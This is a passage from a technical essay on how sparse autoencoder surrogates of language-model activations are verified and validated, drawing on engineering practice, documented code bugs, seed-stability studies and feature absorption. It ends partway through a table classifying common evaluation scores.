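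Margaret Morrison replied that Winsberg exaggerates, because past failures do not make numerical methods unsound and engineers have well-developed techniques for particular kinds of error. Jebeile and Ardourel support her with a theorem that, for a class of linear problems, the computed solution converges to the exact one if the error of a single step vanishes as the steps get smaller and the results stay bounded. An engineer can establish this without experimental data. Against Lenhard, they argue that going back and forth to set the parameters does not permanently mix verification with validation, because once the values are fixed, scientists can carry out both again with separate arguments. They concede that Winsberg is right about a large range of models. How far verification and validation can be separated depends on the field, and the separation is clearest in aerospace and defence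 because they use formal methods most.

Oberkampf and Trucano consider tuning a model to experiments fully defensible if the engineer has shown that the numerical errors are small. They call it "weakly defensible" if the engineer knows the grid is too coarse and tunes the model anyway to improve its agreement with the experiments.

Sparse autoencoders are closer to Winsberg's end of the range than to Morrison's. Programmers can verify the training code separately by running it on small problems with known answers. But researchers have no general theorem for the trained weights like the one for linear problems, and they often choose settings by how well the surrogate agrees with the network. Lenhard's point also applies, since there is no loss to minimise until someone has chosen the penalty. Once the penalty is fixed, however, the set of exact minimisers is fixed too, so the question of how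 far the trained surrogate is from them has a definite answer, even if it is difficult to find.

Researchers can therefore make the verification and validation arguments separately even where they cannot separate the work. They can choose all settings on one set of activations, freeze those settings, estimate the training error by retraining, and then compare the surrogate with the network on inputs not used in any earlier step. If they skip the estimate of training error, good agreement supports only the combination of assumption, loss and training run, and gives little reason to believe that the network uses sparse features.

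### Surrogates trained on downstream loss

One kind of surrogate seems to merge the two questions completely. Instead of training a sparse autoencoder to copy activations, researchers can insert the vector it produces into the network, let the later layers run, and train it to leave the final output unchanged. If $f_e(x)$ is the output with surrogate $e$ inserted and $z(x)$ is the list of feature activations, a typical downstream loss is

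$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f_e(x)\big) + \lambda\,\|z(x)\|_1$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Apart from the penalty, the training loss is now the same number a researcher might report as evidence of agreement with the network.

If the intended use concerns only outputs, this matches the surrogate's training objective to its use and avoids using features on details that the later layers ignore. But agreement on the training inputs is still only calibration, and agreement on new inputs is better evidence, though only about outputs.

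The downstream loss also allows more solutions. Suppose the later layers use only the sum of two activations, and the network has 6 and 4. A surrogate that supplies 9 and 1 has a squared error of 18 as a copy but no downstream error. Leaving the penalty aside, every surrogate that copies the activations perfectly preserves the output, but so do many that don't. Méloux and colleagues describe this effect, in which fewer queries leave more exact solutions.

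Downstream training can produce cancelling errors systematically. Oberkampf and Trucano describe engineers who adjust parameters until the sum of all the errors is zero, and a downstream loss rewards the same thing. In a replacement model with two surrogates trained together, one might make an output 3 too high and the other might learn to lower it by 3. The output would then be right even though both surrogates were wrong. A researcher can check for this by replacing one surrogate with the original component and keeping the other. If the two were compensating, the output will now be off by 3.

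## How is the software behind a surrogate checked?

The software behind a surrogate runs the original network and records its activations, trains the surrogate on them, and then puts the surrogate back into the network to compute scores or explanations. A bug at any stage can produce wrong numbers that look reasonable, so code verification has to cover every stage. The National Research Council recommends testing the smallest parts of a program first, because tests of the larger parts can then rely on the smaller ones.

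### Testing the encoder, decoder and loss

A unit test runs one small part of a program on an input whose correct output the programmer already knows. Two features are enough to test an encoder. If the rows of its weight matrix are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$, both constants are 1 and the input is $(2, 5)$, the feature activations should be 3 and 0. The second is 0 because ReLU turns −2 into zero. This test catches a program that swaps rows and columns or forgets the constants.

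How much a unit test catches depends on its input values. Suppose two tokens activate the same feature, with strengths 3 and 4. The basic sparsity penalty is 7 whether the program sums the activations by token or by feature, so a program that wrongly sums by feature passes the test. If the developer later switches to a penalty that takes the square root of each token's summed squared activations and adds the results, the correct value is still 7, but the faulty program returns $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. The National Research Council gives a similar warning about coverage metrics, which measure how much of the code the tests execute, regardless of the input values.

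Training also needs the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. A programmer can check it by moving one weight $w$ up and down by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(w+h) - \mathcal{L}(w-h)}{2h}$$

This check catches mistakes in hand-written gradients but not in the loss itself, because the program may correctly compute the gradient of the wrong loss. It also raises false alarms where developers deliberately replace the true gradient. For example, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an autoencoder that uses JumpReLU, a function that leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero. If the value is 1.5 and the threshold is 1, moving the threshold slightly doesn't change the output, so the true slope is zero. Anthropic's rule gives −0.5, because training could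 never adjust the threshold if the slope were zero. The programmer has to test the code against that rule instead of the true slope.

Some tests compare two calculations that should agree, so they don't need a known answer. After training, Anthropic rescales every feature so that its decoder column has length 1, which should leave the surrogate's predictions unchanged. The published formulas multiply the encoder row and its constant by the column's old length and divide the column by it. They omit the JumpReLU threshold, which must also be multiplied by the old length. For example, if the column has length 2 and the threshold is 1, a feature whose value before JumpReLU is 0.8 is off. Rescaling raises that value to 1.6, so the feature switches on if the threshold is still 1. Comparing the surrogate's predictions before and after rescaling would expose the mistake. Decode Research's *Releases*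 (2025), the change log of the open library SAELens, records a new test for a similar rescaling step.

Unit tests cannot catch a mistake in the formula the programmer worked from. Anthropic originally printed the range for the decoder's random starting weights as $-1/n$ to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of entries in the input vector. The correct range is $-1/\sqrt{n}$ to $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 4{,}096$ the limits should be ±1/64, so anyone who used the printed range would have started with weights 64 times too small, and a unit test based on it would have passed. Anthropic described this as an error in the text and reported no change to any result. Anthropic's page still lists the decoder matrix as $n \times o$, although the matrix has to turn $m$ feature activations into $o$ outputs. This error is less dangerous because a matrix of the wrong shape usually stops the program with an error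 message.

### Putting the surrogate back into the network

If a researcher replaces an activation vector with a perfect copy of itself, the network's outputs must not change. A ReLU autoencoder can make such a copy with two features for every entry $x_i$ of the vector, one for positive values and one for negative values:

$$x_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) - \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

The researcher sets these weights by hand, so the test uses the real encoder and decoder code but does not depend on training. It catches a program that reads from one layer and writes to another, or that fails to undo a scaling factor. However, it misses a program that never inserts the surrogate, since the outputs don't change in that case either. To rule this out, the researcher can insert a vector of zeros and confirm that the outputs change.

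A related test uses a trained surrogate and adds its error back. Decode Research documents an option in SAELens that does this:

$$\hat{x} + (x - \hat{x}) = x$$

When the surrogate's stored error is added back to its output $\hat{x}$, the network's outputs should match the original ones, apart from rounding. This test catches a program that stores the error for one token and adds it to another. But it can't detect a faulty surrogate, because the sum equals the network's original value for any $\hat{x}$. If the network's value is 5 and the surrogate gives 3, the error is 2. If a bug makes the surrogate give −40, the error is 45, and the sum is still 5.

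The local replacement model in *Circuit Tracing* adds errors back in the same way and also keeps the attention patterns fixed, so its activations and outputs match the original network's exactly, although it may still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues use it to draw an attribution graph, whose edges show how much each active feature, token or error contributes directly to later features and to the output. These edges provide another exact test. Let $a_s$ be the activation of source $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ the weight of its connection to feature $t$. The value of feature $t$ before its nonlinear function must then be the sum of its incoming edges, plus the encoder's constant if it has one:

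$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

A missing or double-counted connection breaks this equality, unless another mistake cancels it. The researcher has to run the test on the full graph, because Ameisen and colleagues typically prune about nine tenths of the nodes before anyone looks at it.

### Comparing activations with a reference implementation

The tests that insert a surrogate compare the network with itself, so they pass even if the program runs the network incorrectly. A researcher can catch this error by running the same text through the network developer's own program and comparing the activations layer by layer.

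OpenAI discovered a mistake of this kind after publishing *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of a neuron in GPT-2, an older language model, and then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations. The explanation's score depended on how well the predictions matched the real activations. Together, the explanation and GPT-4 acted as a surrogate for the neuron.

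In August 2023, OpenAI added a notice about a bug to *Automated interpretability* (2023), the project's code repository. The program had run GPT-2 with an optimised version of GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, instead of GPT-2's original version. In GPT-2 small, the resulting error in activations was 0.0090 at the median and 0.1736 at the 99.9th percentile. OpenAI wrote that the model behaved very similarly with both versions. It gave no error sizes for GPT-2 XL, the larger model that the main data set covers. It also did not correct the published explanations and scores, or report how much the correct activations would have changed the scores. The bug was missed in at least one review, since the project's paper thanks a colleague for checking the code.

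Comparing a program with a reference program does not reveal mistakes that both share, or mistakes in text preparation if both receive the same wrongly prepared text. In October 2025, Decode Research fixed a text-preparation mistake in SAELens. A setting that should have added a marker at the beginning of each text did not work when users kept texts separate instead of joining them.

### Regression tests

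A regression test repeats an earlier calculation after every change to the code and compares the new result with the stored one. It catches accidental changes, but if the stored result was wrong, the test will fail when someone corrects the error.

*SAE Bench*, a suite of evaluations for sparse autoencoders, has unit tests that run automatically on every proposed change. Its larger acceptance tests require too many resources to run each time, so *SAE Bench* recommends running them by hand before big changes. A separate, frozen version of the code reproduces the results in the paper. Even with correct code, some evaluations give slightly different results when the number of texts processed at once changes, so a regression test has to fix that number or allow a small tolerance.

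Surrogates often remain in use after the library that produced them has changed. In September 2025, Decode Research corrected how SAELens converted older TopK autoencoders when loading them. In October it fixed an evaluation function whose default behaviour differed from that of the equivalent command. Either problem could give two researchers different results for the same surrogate. Decode Research did not link these fixes to any published claim.

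### Manufactured solutions

Most realistic equations have no known exact solution to compare a program's output with. In the method of manufactured solutions, the programmer gets around this by choosing a solution, substituting it into the equation and working out which problem it solves.

A metal bar of length 1 has its ends held at temperature zero while a heater warms the rest. In suitable units, the steady temperature $u(x)$ satisfies $-u''(x) = s(x)$, where $s(x)$ is the heat supplied at each point. If the programmer chooses $u(x) = \sin(\pi x)$, the heat supply must be $s(x) = \pi^2 \sin(\pi x)$. The program receives only $s$ and should return approximately $u$. A standard second-order method gives an error at the middle of the bar of 0.053 with four grid intervals, 0.013 with eight and 0.0032 with sixteen. Each doubling of the number of intervals cuts the error to about a quarter,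 as expected for a second-order method.

The test concerns only the mathematics, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could build such a heater. The National Research Council advises choosing solutions with features known to be difficult, such as abrupt changes near a boundary. It also warns that complicated equations lead to long source terms, which programmers must handle with great care.

Researchers can check the software that trains a sparse autoencoder by running it on generated data with a known dictionary. The researcher chooses a set of directions, decides how often each is active, generates random sparse combinations of them and gives only those combinations to the training program. The learned dictionary should match the chosen one, apart from the order of its features. To test difficult cases, the researcher can include directions that are rarely active, nearly parallel or often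 active together.

The analogy is imperfect because the chosen dictionary need not minimise the loss. Suppose there is a single concept with strength 1, and the autoencoder's decoder column already points in the right direction and has length 1. If the feature's activation is $a$, the basic loss is

$$(1 - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

and its minimum is at $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a correct program should return 0.9. A researcher who expected 1 would look for a bug that does not exist.

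In larger problems, failure to recover the dictionary also doesn't necessarily mean the code is wrong, because training may get stuck even if the code is correct. Solution verification covers how well training recovers known dictionaries. To test the code alone, the researcher can use a problem small enough to solve by hand and start training at the exact answer. A correct program stays at that answer, which is 0.9 when $\lambda = 0.2$.

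### A bug that lowered the loss

Some features of a sparse autoencoder become "dead", meaning that they are zero on every input. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative values, so ordinary training can't revive them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) proposed a remedy called ghost grads. It takes features that have been inactive for two million tokens, recalculates them with an exponential function, whose slope is always positive, and trains them to reconstruct the part of the activation vector that the live features miss. Anthropic reported that this left few or no dead features, and that for the same number of live features, the autoencoders did at least as well as with its earlier method, resampling.

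A month later, Anthropic reported that its code had marked all features as dead for the first steps of training. A unit test could have caught this, since no feature can have been inactive for two million tokens when training has just begun. Tests on the finished surrogate could not have caught it, because the bug affected how the program trained the surrogate, not how the surrogate ran afterwards. Watching the loss would not have helped either, because the training loss got worse when Anthropic removed the bug.

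The program was therefore an incorrect implementation of ghost grads, even though it worked better. The same code would have been correct if Anthropic had specified that the method treats all features as dead at the start.

In the same update, Anthropic wrote that ghost grads helped a lot with one-layer models but that, in its first experiments, they had made little difference with larger ones. In March, Anthropic reported that after further changes, including bug fixes, it no longer saw meaningful improvements from several earlier techniques. It also added notes to its January and February posts saying that its views on ghost grads had changed. It still thought the techniques had improved the training process it used at the time. Anthropic did not identify which changes had made the difference, so there is no good reason to attribute its change of view to the bug it described in February.

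### Why agreement between two programs is not verification

Another way to look for bugs is to write the program twice and compare the results. The National Research Council accepts that this can provide valuable information but does not count it as verification, because the second program may also be impossible to verify and the two programs may be solving slightly different problems. The Council prefers a reference solution from a distinct method whose error is under control.

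*A note on ghost grads* also describes the same error in a couple of independent implementations of ghost grads. Suppose an activation is 10, the live features contribute 4 and the decoder's constant is 3. The autoencoder returns 7, so the dead features should be trained to supply the missing 3. The faulty programs added the constant to the dead features' output a second time. The constant alone equals the missing 3, so training pushes the dead features towards contributing nothing. Two programs with this mistake could agree perfectly. The note does not name the implementations or connect them with any published result.

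Several groups have rewritten the software for attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe one such library in *circuit-tracer*. It can run on either of two software packages. They used it to reproduce an earlier finding about the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the language model Gemma-2 2B, they found features for Texas, as the earlier study had in other models. When they reversed and amplified these features and strengthened the features for California, the model's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

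This is good evidence that the library is useful, but it is a weak test of the code. The networks and transcoders differed from those in the earlier study, so the numbers were not expected to match, and a graph whose edge weights were all 10% too large might have led to the same conclusion. A stricter test would run two libraries on the same network, transcoders and sentence and compare every edge.

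Even the same name for a score does not guarantee the same calculation. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher, compared sparse autoencoders with k-means clustering, which sorts activations into groups and represents each activation by the centre of its group. He computed the explained variance of the clusters himself and took the figures for the autoencoders from Neuronpedia. For activation $n$, let $e_n$ be the squared reconstruction error and $v_n$ the squared distance from the mean. His formula and the one behind the published figures were

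$$1 - \frac{\sum_n e_n}{\sum_n v_n} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{e_n}{v_n}$$

If half of the activations have $v_n = 90$ and $e_n = 9$, and the other half have $v_n = 10$ and $e_n = 5$, the first formula gives 86% and the second 70%.

Heimersheim first reported that clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and that only autoencoders with more than 100 active features matched it. After he used one formula throughout and corrected a smaller mistake, clustering explained 72% to 87%, about as much as basic autoencoders but less than improved ones. He withdrew the original comparison and concluded that the corrected result was evidence neither for nor against sparse autoencoders. He found the two formulas roughly proportional within a layer, so comparisons that had used either one consistently were largely unaffected.

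## Did training find the dictionary it was meant to find?

Even with correct code, training may stop or get stuck before it reaches the minimiser of the loss. Researchers rarely know that minimiser, so for solution verification they have to rely on indirect signs, such as a flat loss curve or agreement between separate runs, or use artificial data generated from a dictionary they chose.

### What it means for a dictionary to converge

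Engineers say that a simulation has converged when its answer almost stops changing as the grid gets finer. For a dictionary, "converged" could mean that the loss has stopped falling, that the weights have stopped changing, that separate training runs find the same features, or that those runs give the same value for a quantity of interest, such as the effect of removing a concept.

An autoencoder's loss and weights can both converge to the wrong dictionary, so a flat loss curve doesn't show that training found the right one. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives an example with two concepts, at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an autoencoder with two features, only one of which may be active at a time. The first feature responds equally to both concepts and has the decoder column $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$. The second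 is dead. The autoencoder returns $(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2})$ for either concept, with a squared error of $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so the loss summed over both is 1. A dictionary with one feature per concept would have a loss of 0, but training never reaches it because no small change to the first feature lowers the loss and the dead feature has a gradient of zero.

Dead features are easy to count, but the count depends on the definition. In its ghost grads work, Anthropic counted a feature as dead if it had not activated for two million tokens. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used a threshold of just over 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens. A rare concept might not occur in so few tokens, and a working feature for it would then be counted as dead.

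On real activations, the loss can flatten long before training is finished. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained a JumpReLU autoencoder whose loss seemed to have levelled off after 5% of the training steps, with an explained variance of 0.80. At that point, most decoder columns were still close to their random starting directions. The explained variance eventually reached 0.86, so the unexplained share fell by 30% after the apparent plateau, from 0.20 to 0.14.

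Engineers can do more than watch a curve flatten. For the metal bar with the manufactured solution, the computed temperature at the middle is 1.013 with eight intervals and 1.003 with sixteen. Since the method is second-order, an engineer who did not know the exact answer could estimate it from these two results:

$$u_0 \approx u_h + \frac{u_h - u_{2h}}{2^2 - 1} = 1.003 + \frac{1.003 - 1.013}{3} \approx 1.000$$

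Researchers cannot extrapolate like this for dictionary training because they have no predicted rate. Enlarging a dictionary also isn't equivalent to refining a grid, because it can change the features. For example, a small dictionary may have one feature for words that start with L, while a larger one has separate features for uppercase and lowercase L. Researchers call this feature splitting.

### Do separate runs find the same features?

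Each training run starts from random weights, which the program generates from a number called the seed. If training reliably found a single best dictionary, runs with different seeds would end with the same features. An early paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning (2024)*, reported that training was robust to the seed, based on two seeds at several layers and sparsity settings.

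Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on one MLP of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the features one to one, regardless of their position, to maximize the average cosine similarity of the pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They matched encoder rows and decoder columns separately, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

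By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding features or allowing more of them to be active reduced it. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any other run. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Training a single dictionary will therefore probably miss interpretable features that another run would have found.

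Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on GPT-2. For each feature of one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 had a decoder column whose cosine similarity with the feature's own was at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable. These figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the networks differ and this test ignores the encoders.

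The same experiment comes closest to a grid refinement study. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%. There is no theoretical value to compare this with.

This instability matters less for some uses than the percentages suggest. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The unstable features of different runs also covered much the same region of activation space. This suggests that the runs used different axes for the same region, as in the earlier example of an autoencoder that can be rotated without changing its loss. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 80 artificial concepts in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. Features for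 the 80 matched almost perfectly across runs, but those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They caution that other mechanisms may also produce unstable features in real models.

High agreement between runs does not show that a dictionary is good, either. Basic ReLU autoencoders with about 62 active features had only 0.3% unstable features, compared with 10% for TopK autoencoders with 64 active features, but their explained variance was lower (0.83 versus 0.89). Separate runs can also agree on a wrong dictionary if the loss favours it.

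A quantity of interest may not converge even when the loss does. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained four variants of one architecture with three seeds each and scored them on a standard set of benchmarks. On several scores, including one for how well a single feature identifies a concept, a different variant came out best with each seed, so picking the best variant after training each one only once would have been largely a matter of chance.

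### Recovering a known dictionary

Researchers can use artificial data to test whether features are correct as well as repeatable. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated activations by adding about 20 of them at a time, with varying strengths. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, so both settings matched the data.

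The experiments covered four architectures: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK keeps the largest feature activations across a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. Matryoshka also trains the first part of the feature list to reconstruct the network's activations without the rest.

In the simpler setting, where all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three architectures had explained variances of about 0.67 and recovered almost none. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had a feature with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

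In the more realistic setting, the most common concept appeared in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in 3 in a million. All four architectures reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered only 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all of the recovered concepts were among the most common.

Explained variance can reach 0.71 with only 9% of concepts recovered because it depends mostly on occurrences, whereas the recovery rate counts every concept equally. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of concepts account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The recovery rate is more relevant to someone searching for a rare concept, but neither figure shows why training missed the other concepts.

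### Evaluating the loss at the true dictionary

Researchers can also compare the training loss of the true dictionary with that of the trained one, using the same new data and sparsity setting. This can help distinguish a failure of the optimiser from a mistake in the objective.

If the true dictionary has a lower loss than the trained one, the optimiser failed to find a better solution. If it has a higher loss, the objective was wrong, because even a perfect optimiser would not have chosen the true dictionary. The optimiser may have failed in that case too, since another dictionary might have an even lower loss than the trained one. The losses can also tie, in which case the loss gives no reason to prefer the true dictionary. Tang and colleagues, for example, found autoencoders with a loss of almost zero that had recovered none of the true concepts.

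*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) compares trained and true dictionaries for BatchTopK autoencoders when the number of active features is set wrongly. The data contained 50 perpendicular concepts in 100 dimensions. Some tended to occur together, and 11 were active on average. Training recovered the true concepts when the number of active features was set to 11, but when it was set to 5, every feature mixed several concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then put the true dictionary into an autoencoder with the same limit of 5. On 100,000 samples, the mean squared error was 2.73 for the trained dictionary and 4.88 for the true one, so the objective was wrong for recovering the true concepts.

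A smaller example shows why mixing lowers the error. Suppose two perpendicular concepts, A and B, both have strength 1. Both occur in half of the inputs, each occurs alone in a quarter, and only one feature may be active at a time. With one feature for A and one for B, the autoencoder misses a concept whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.5. Replacing B's feature with one that points halfway between A and B lets the autoencoder reconstruct the pair perfectly. The error is now 0.5 when B occurs alone and zero otherwise, so the average falls to 0.125.

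Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when the limit is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum. In an experiment with five concepts, two of them active on average, they started training at the true dictionary with the average number of active features set to 1.8, and training moved away from that dictionary.

Another of their experiments looks like a failure of the optimiser. On the data with 50 concepts, they started training with a limit of 2, raised it to the correct 11 over 25,000 steps and trained for another 5,000. Many features were still wrong, even though an ordinary run with a limit of 11 had found the right ones. Training succeeded when they started at 20 and lowered the limit to 11. They suggest that the low starting limit led training into a local minimum that is hard to leave. They do not give the loss at the true dictionary for this run, but it should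 be close to zero, because perpendicular concepts do not interfere and the final limit leaves room for almost all of the active ones. A longer final stage might have corrected some of the wrong features.

These results undermine the common practice of comparing autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active features. If that number is too low, a wrong dictionary scores better than the true one. For real networks, where nobody knows the right number, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the decoder columns overlap, because mixing features makes the columns more alike. In two small language models, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active features, and the features identified concepts best near that same number. Many published autoencoders have fewer than 100 active features. The overlap can be nearly constant over a wide range of numbers,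 so the method is better at ruling out numbers that are too low than at finding the best one.

The comparison at the true dictionary also needs a suitable encoder. If the concepts are perpendicular, the encoder can use the true directions, but crowded directions interfere with one another. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the other 19 active concepts typically disturb the reading of any one concept by about $0.1 \times \sqrt{19} \approx 0.44$ of its strength. With nearly 3,200 absent concepts, dozens will look as strong as one that is present. A researcher should therefore fix the true dictionary and train an encoder for it. If the resulting loss is lower than the trained dictionary's, the optimiser failed. If it is still higher, the cause could be the objective or a badly trained encoder.

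Korznikov and colleagues do not report the loss at the true dictionary, so the cause of the low recovery rates they found remains open. In the simpler setting, TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the concepts. They attribute this success to TopK's strict limit on every input, which allows fewer alternative solutions. One could test this explanation by putting TopK's dictionary into a BatchTopK autoencoder and comparing the losses. In the setting with unequal frequencies, a concept that occurs in 3 of a million inputs affects the loss so little that the objective may barely reward learning it.

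### Feature absorption

A sparsity penalty can also favour a wrong dictionary when one concept implies another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *A is for Absorption* with the word "short". The correct dictionary activates two features for it, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". An autoencoder can activate only the "short" feature if that feature also supplies the "starts with S" direction. The paper calls this "feature absorption".

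Suppose the two directions are perpendicular, both concepts have strength 1 and every decoder column has length 1. The correct dictionary then has a penalty of $2\lambda$ on "short". A combined feature produces the same vector with a single activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so its penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction is perfect either way, so the correct dictionary has the higher loss and the problem lies in the objective. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss in a similar setting. In their toy experiment, an autoencoder recovered four concepts perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorbed one of them when another occurred only alongside it.

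They found the same pattern in a published autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B. One feature seemed to detect words starting with S but stayed off for "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. Silencing the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. If they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature before silencing it, there was no longer a significant effect. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it. Since absorption lowers the training loss, autoencoders trained from different seeds may well learn the same absorption.

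Korznikov and colleagues' artificial concepts occur independently, so they cannot produce this kind of absorption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) later built a benchmark, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. Some of the concepts form hierarchies or tend to occur together. None of the five architectures they tested recovered the concepts perfectly. Matryoshka autoencoders had the best features despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time to fit whatever is still missing, gave the best reconstruction, but its features were poor. The best autoencoders detected concepts with an average F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Simple classifiers trained with the correct answers reached 0.97.

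Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck lies in the architectures and their training, because the data are sparse sums of directions by construction. However, their autoencoders had only 4,096 features, too few to contain the whole dictionary, and squared error encourages mixing concepts when features are too few. They consider this shortage realistic, since real networks probably also have more concepts than an autoencoder has features. The ranking of architectures is not settled. When Korznikov and colleagues tested four architectures on the same benchmark, Matryoshka recovered concepts worst and TopK best, but the two groups used different settings and measures of recovery.

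### Trained dictionaries against random ones

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features each, against three partly random baselines. In the first, the decoder kept its random starting directions. In the second, each decoder column could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In the third, the encoder's directions stayed random, and training adjusted only the encoder's thresholds and the decoder.

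The table shows results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active features. Probing measures how accurately a single feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession, and guessing would score 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

| Score | Fully trained | Decoder near its start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
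|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe features and then predict from each description which texts would activate the feature. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its initial values. Dead features were rare even with a frozen decoder (0.5%) or a frozen encoder (1%), so a low count of them is weak evidence that the live features are right.

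The paper summarises its results as showing that random baselines match trained autoencoders, with scores of 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The 0.69 is from the frozen decoder, which did badly on editing, and the 0.73 is from the decoder kept near its starting values, which did badly on probing.

The decoder near its start also had more freedom than its name suggests. Each column had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which let it turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary true direction has practically no chance of lying within reach of any column, but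 partial alignment may be enough for editing. The editing score was 0.68 with a stricter limit of 0.95 and 0.55 with a frozen decoder.

When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, and both probing and the interpretability score depend on those activations. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter baseline for both measures. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

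Trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama with three seeds each. With so few seeds, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence of equality. Chanin measured the noise in the probing score by evaluating one autoencoder five times on the same layer of Gemma. Two single evaluations had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, which is more than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69. When probes could use five features, the threshold was about 0.012. With five features, Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder scored 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the best baseline.

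Training therefore finds something that random directions lack, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that it has found the right dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new architecture also train the three baselines and report how much the results differ on every score.

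## Which question does each common score answer?

Papers on sparse autoencoders usually report several scores, such as explained variance, the number of active features and the quality of feature labels. These scores measure different things, so a surrogate can do well on one and badly on another. The table classifies ten common practices by the question each one answers. The classification is an interpretation, since researchers seldom describe these practices in engineering terms.

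| Practice | What it compares with what | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | The surrogate's copy with the network's activations, on the training data, plus any sparsity penalty | Partly verification (is training still improving?), otherwise calibration | Whether a lower loss exists, and whether the lowest loss gives the right features |
| Held-out explained variance | The surrogate's copy with the network's activations, on new inputs | Validation, for copying activations | Whether the missing part matters to the network |
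| Average number of active features | The measured number with the developer's target, if there is one | Weak verification | How many concepts the network uses at once |
| Share of dead features | Each feature's activity with zero, over a chosen number of tokens | Weak verification | Whether the live features are right |
| Loss recovered | The network's prediction loss with the surrogate spliced in, with its original loss and a baseline | Validation, for preserving average predictions | Rare behaviours, and how the surrogate gets its result |
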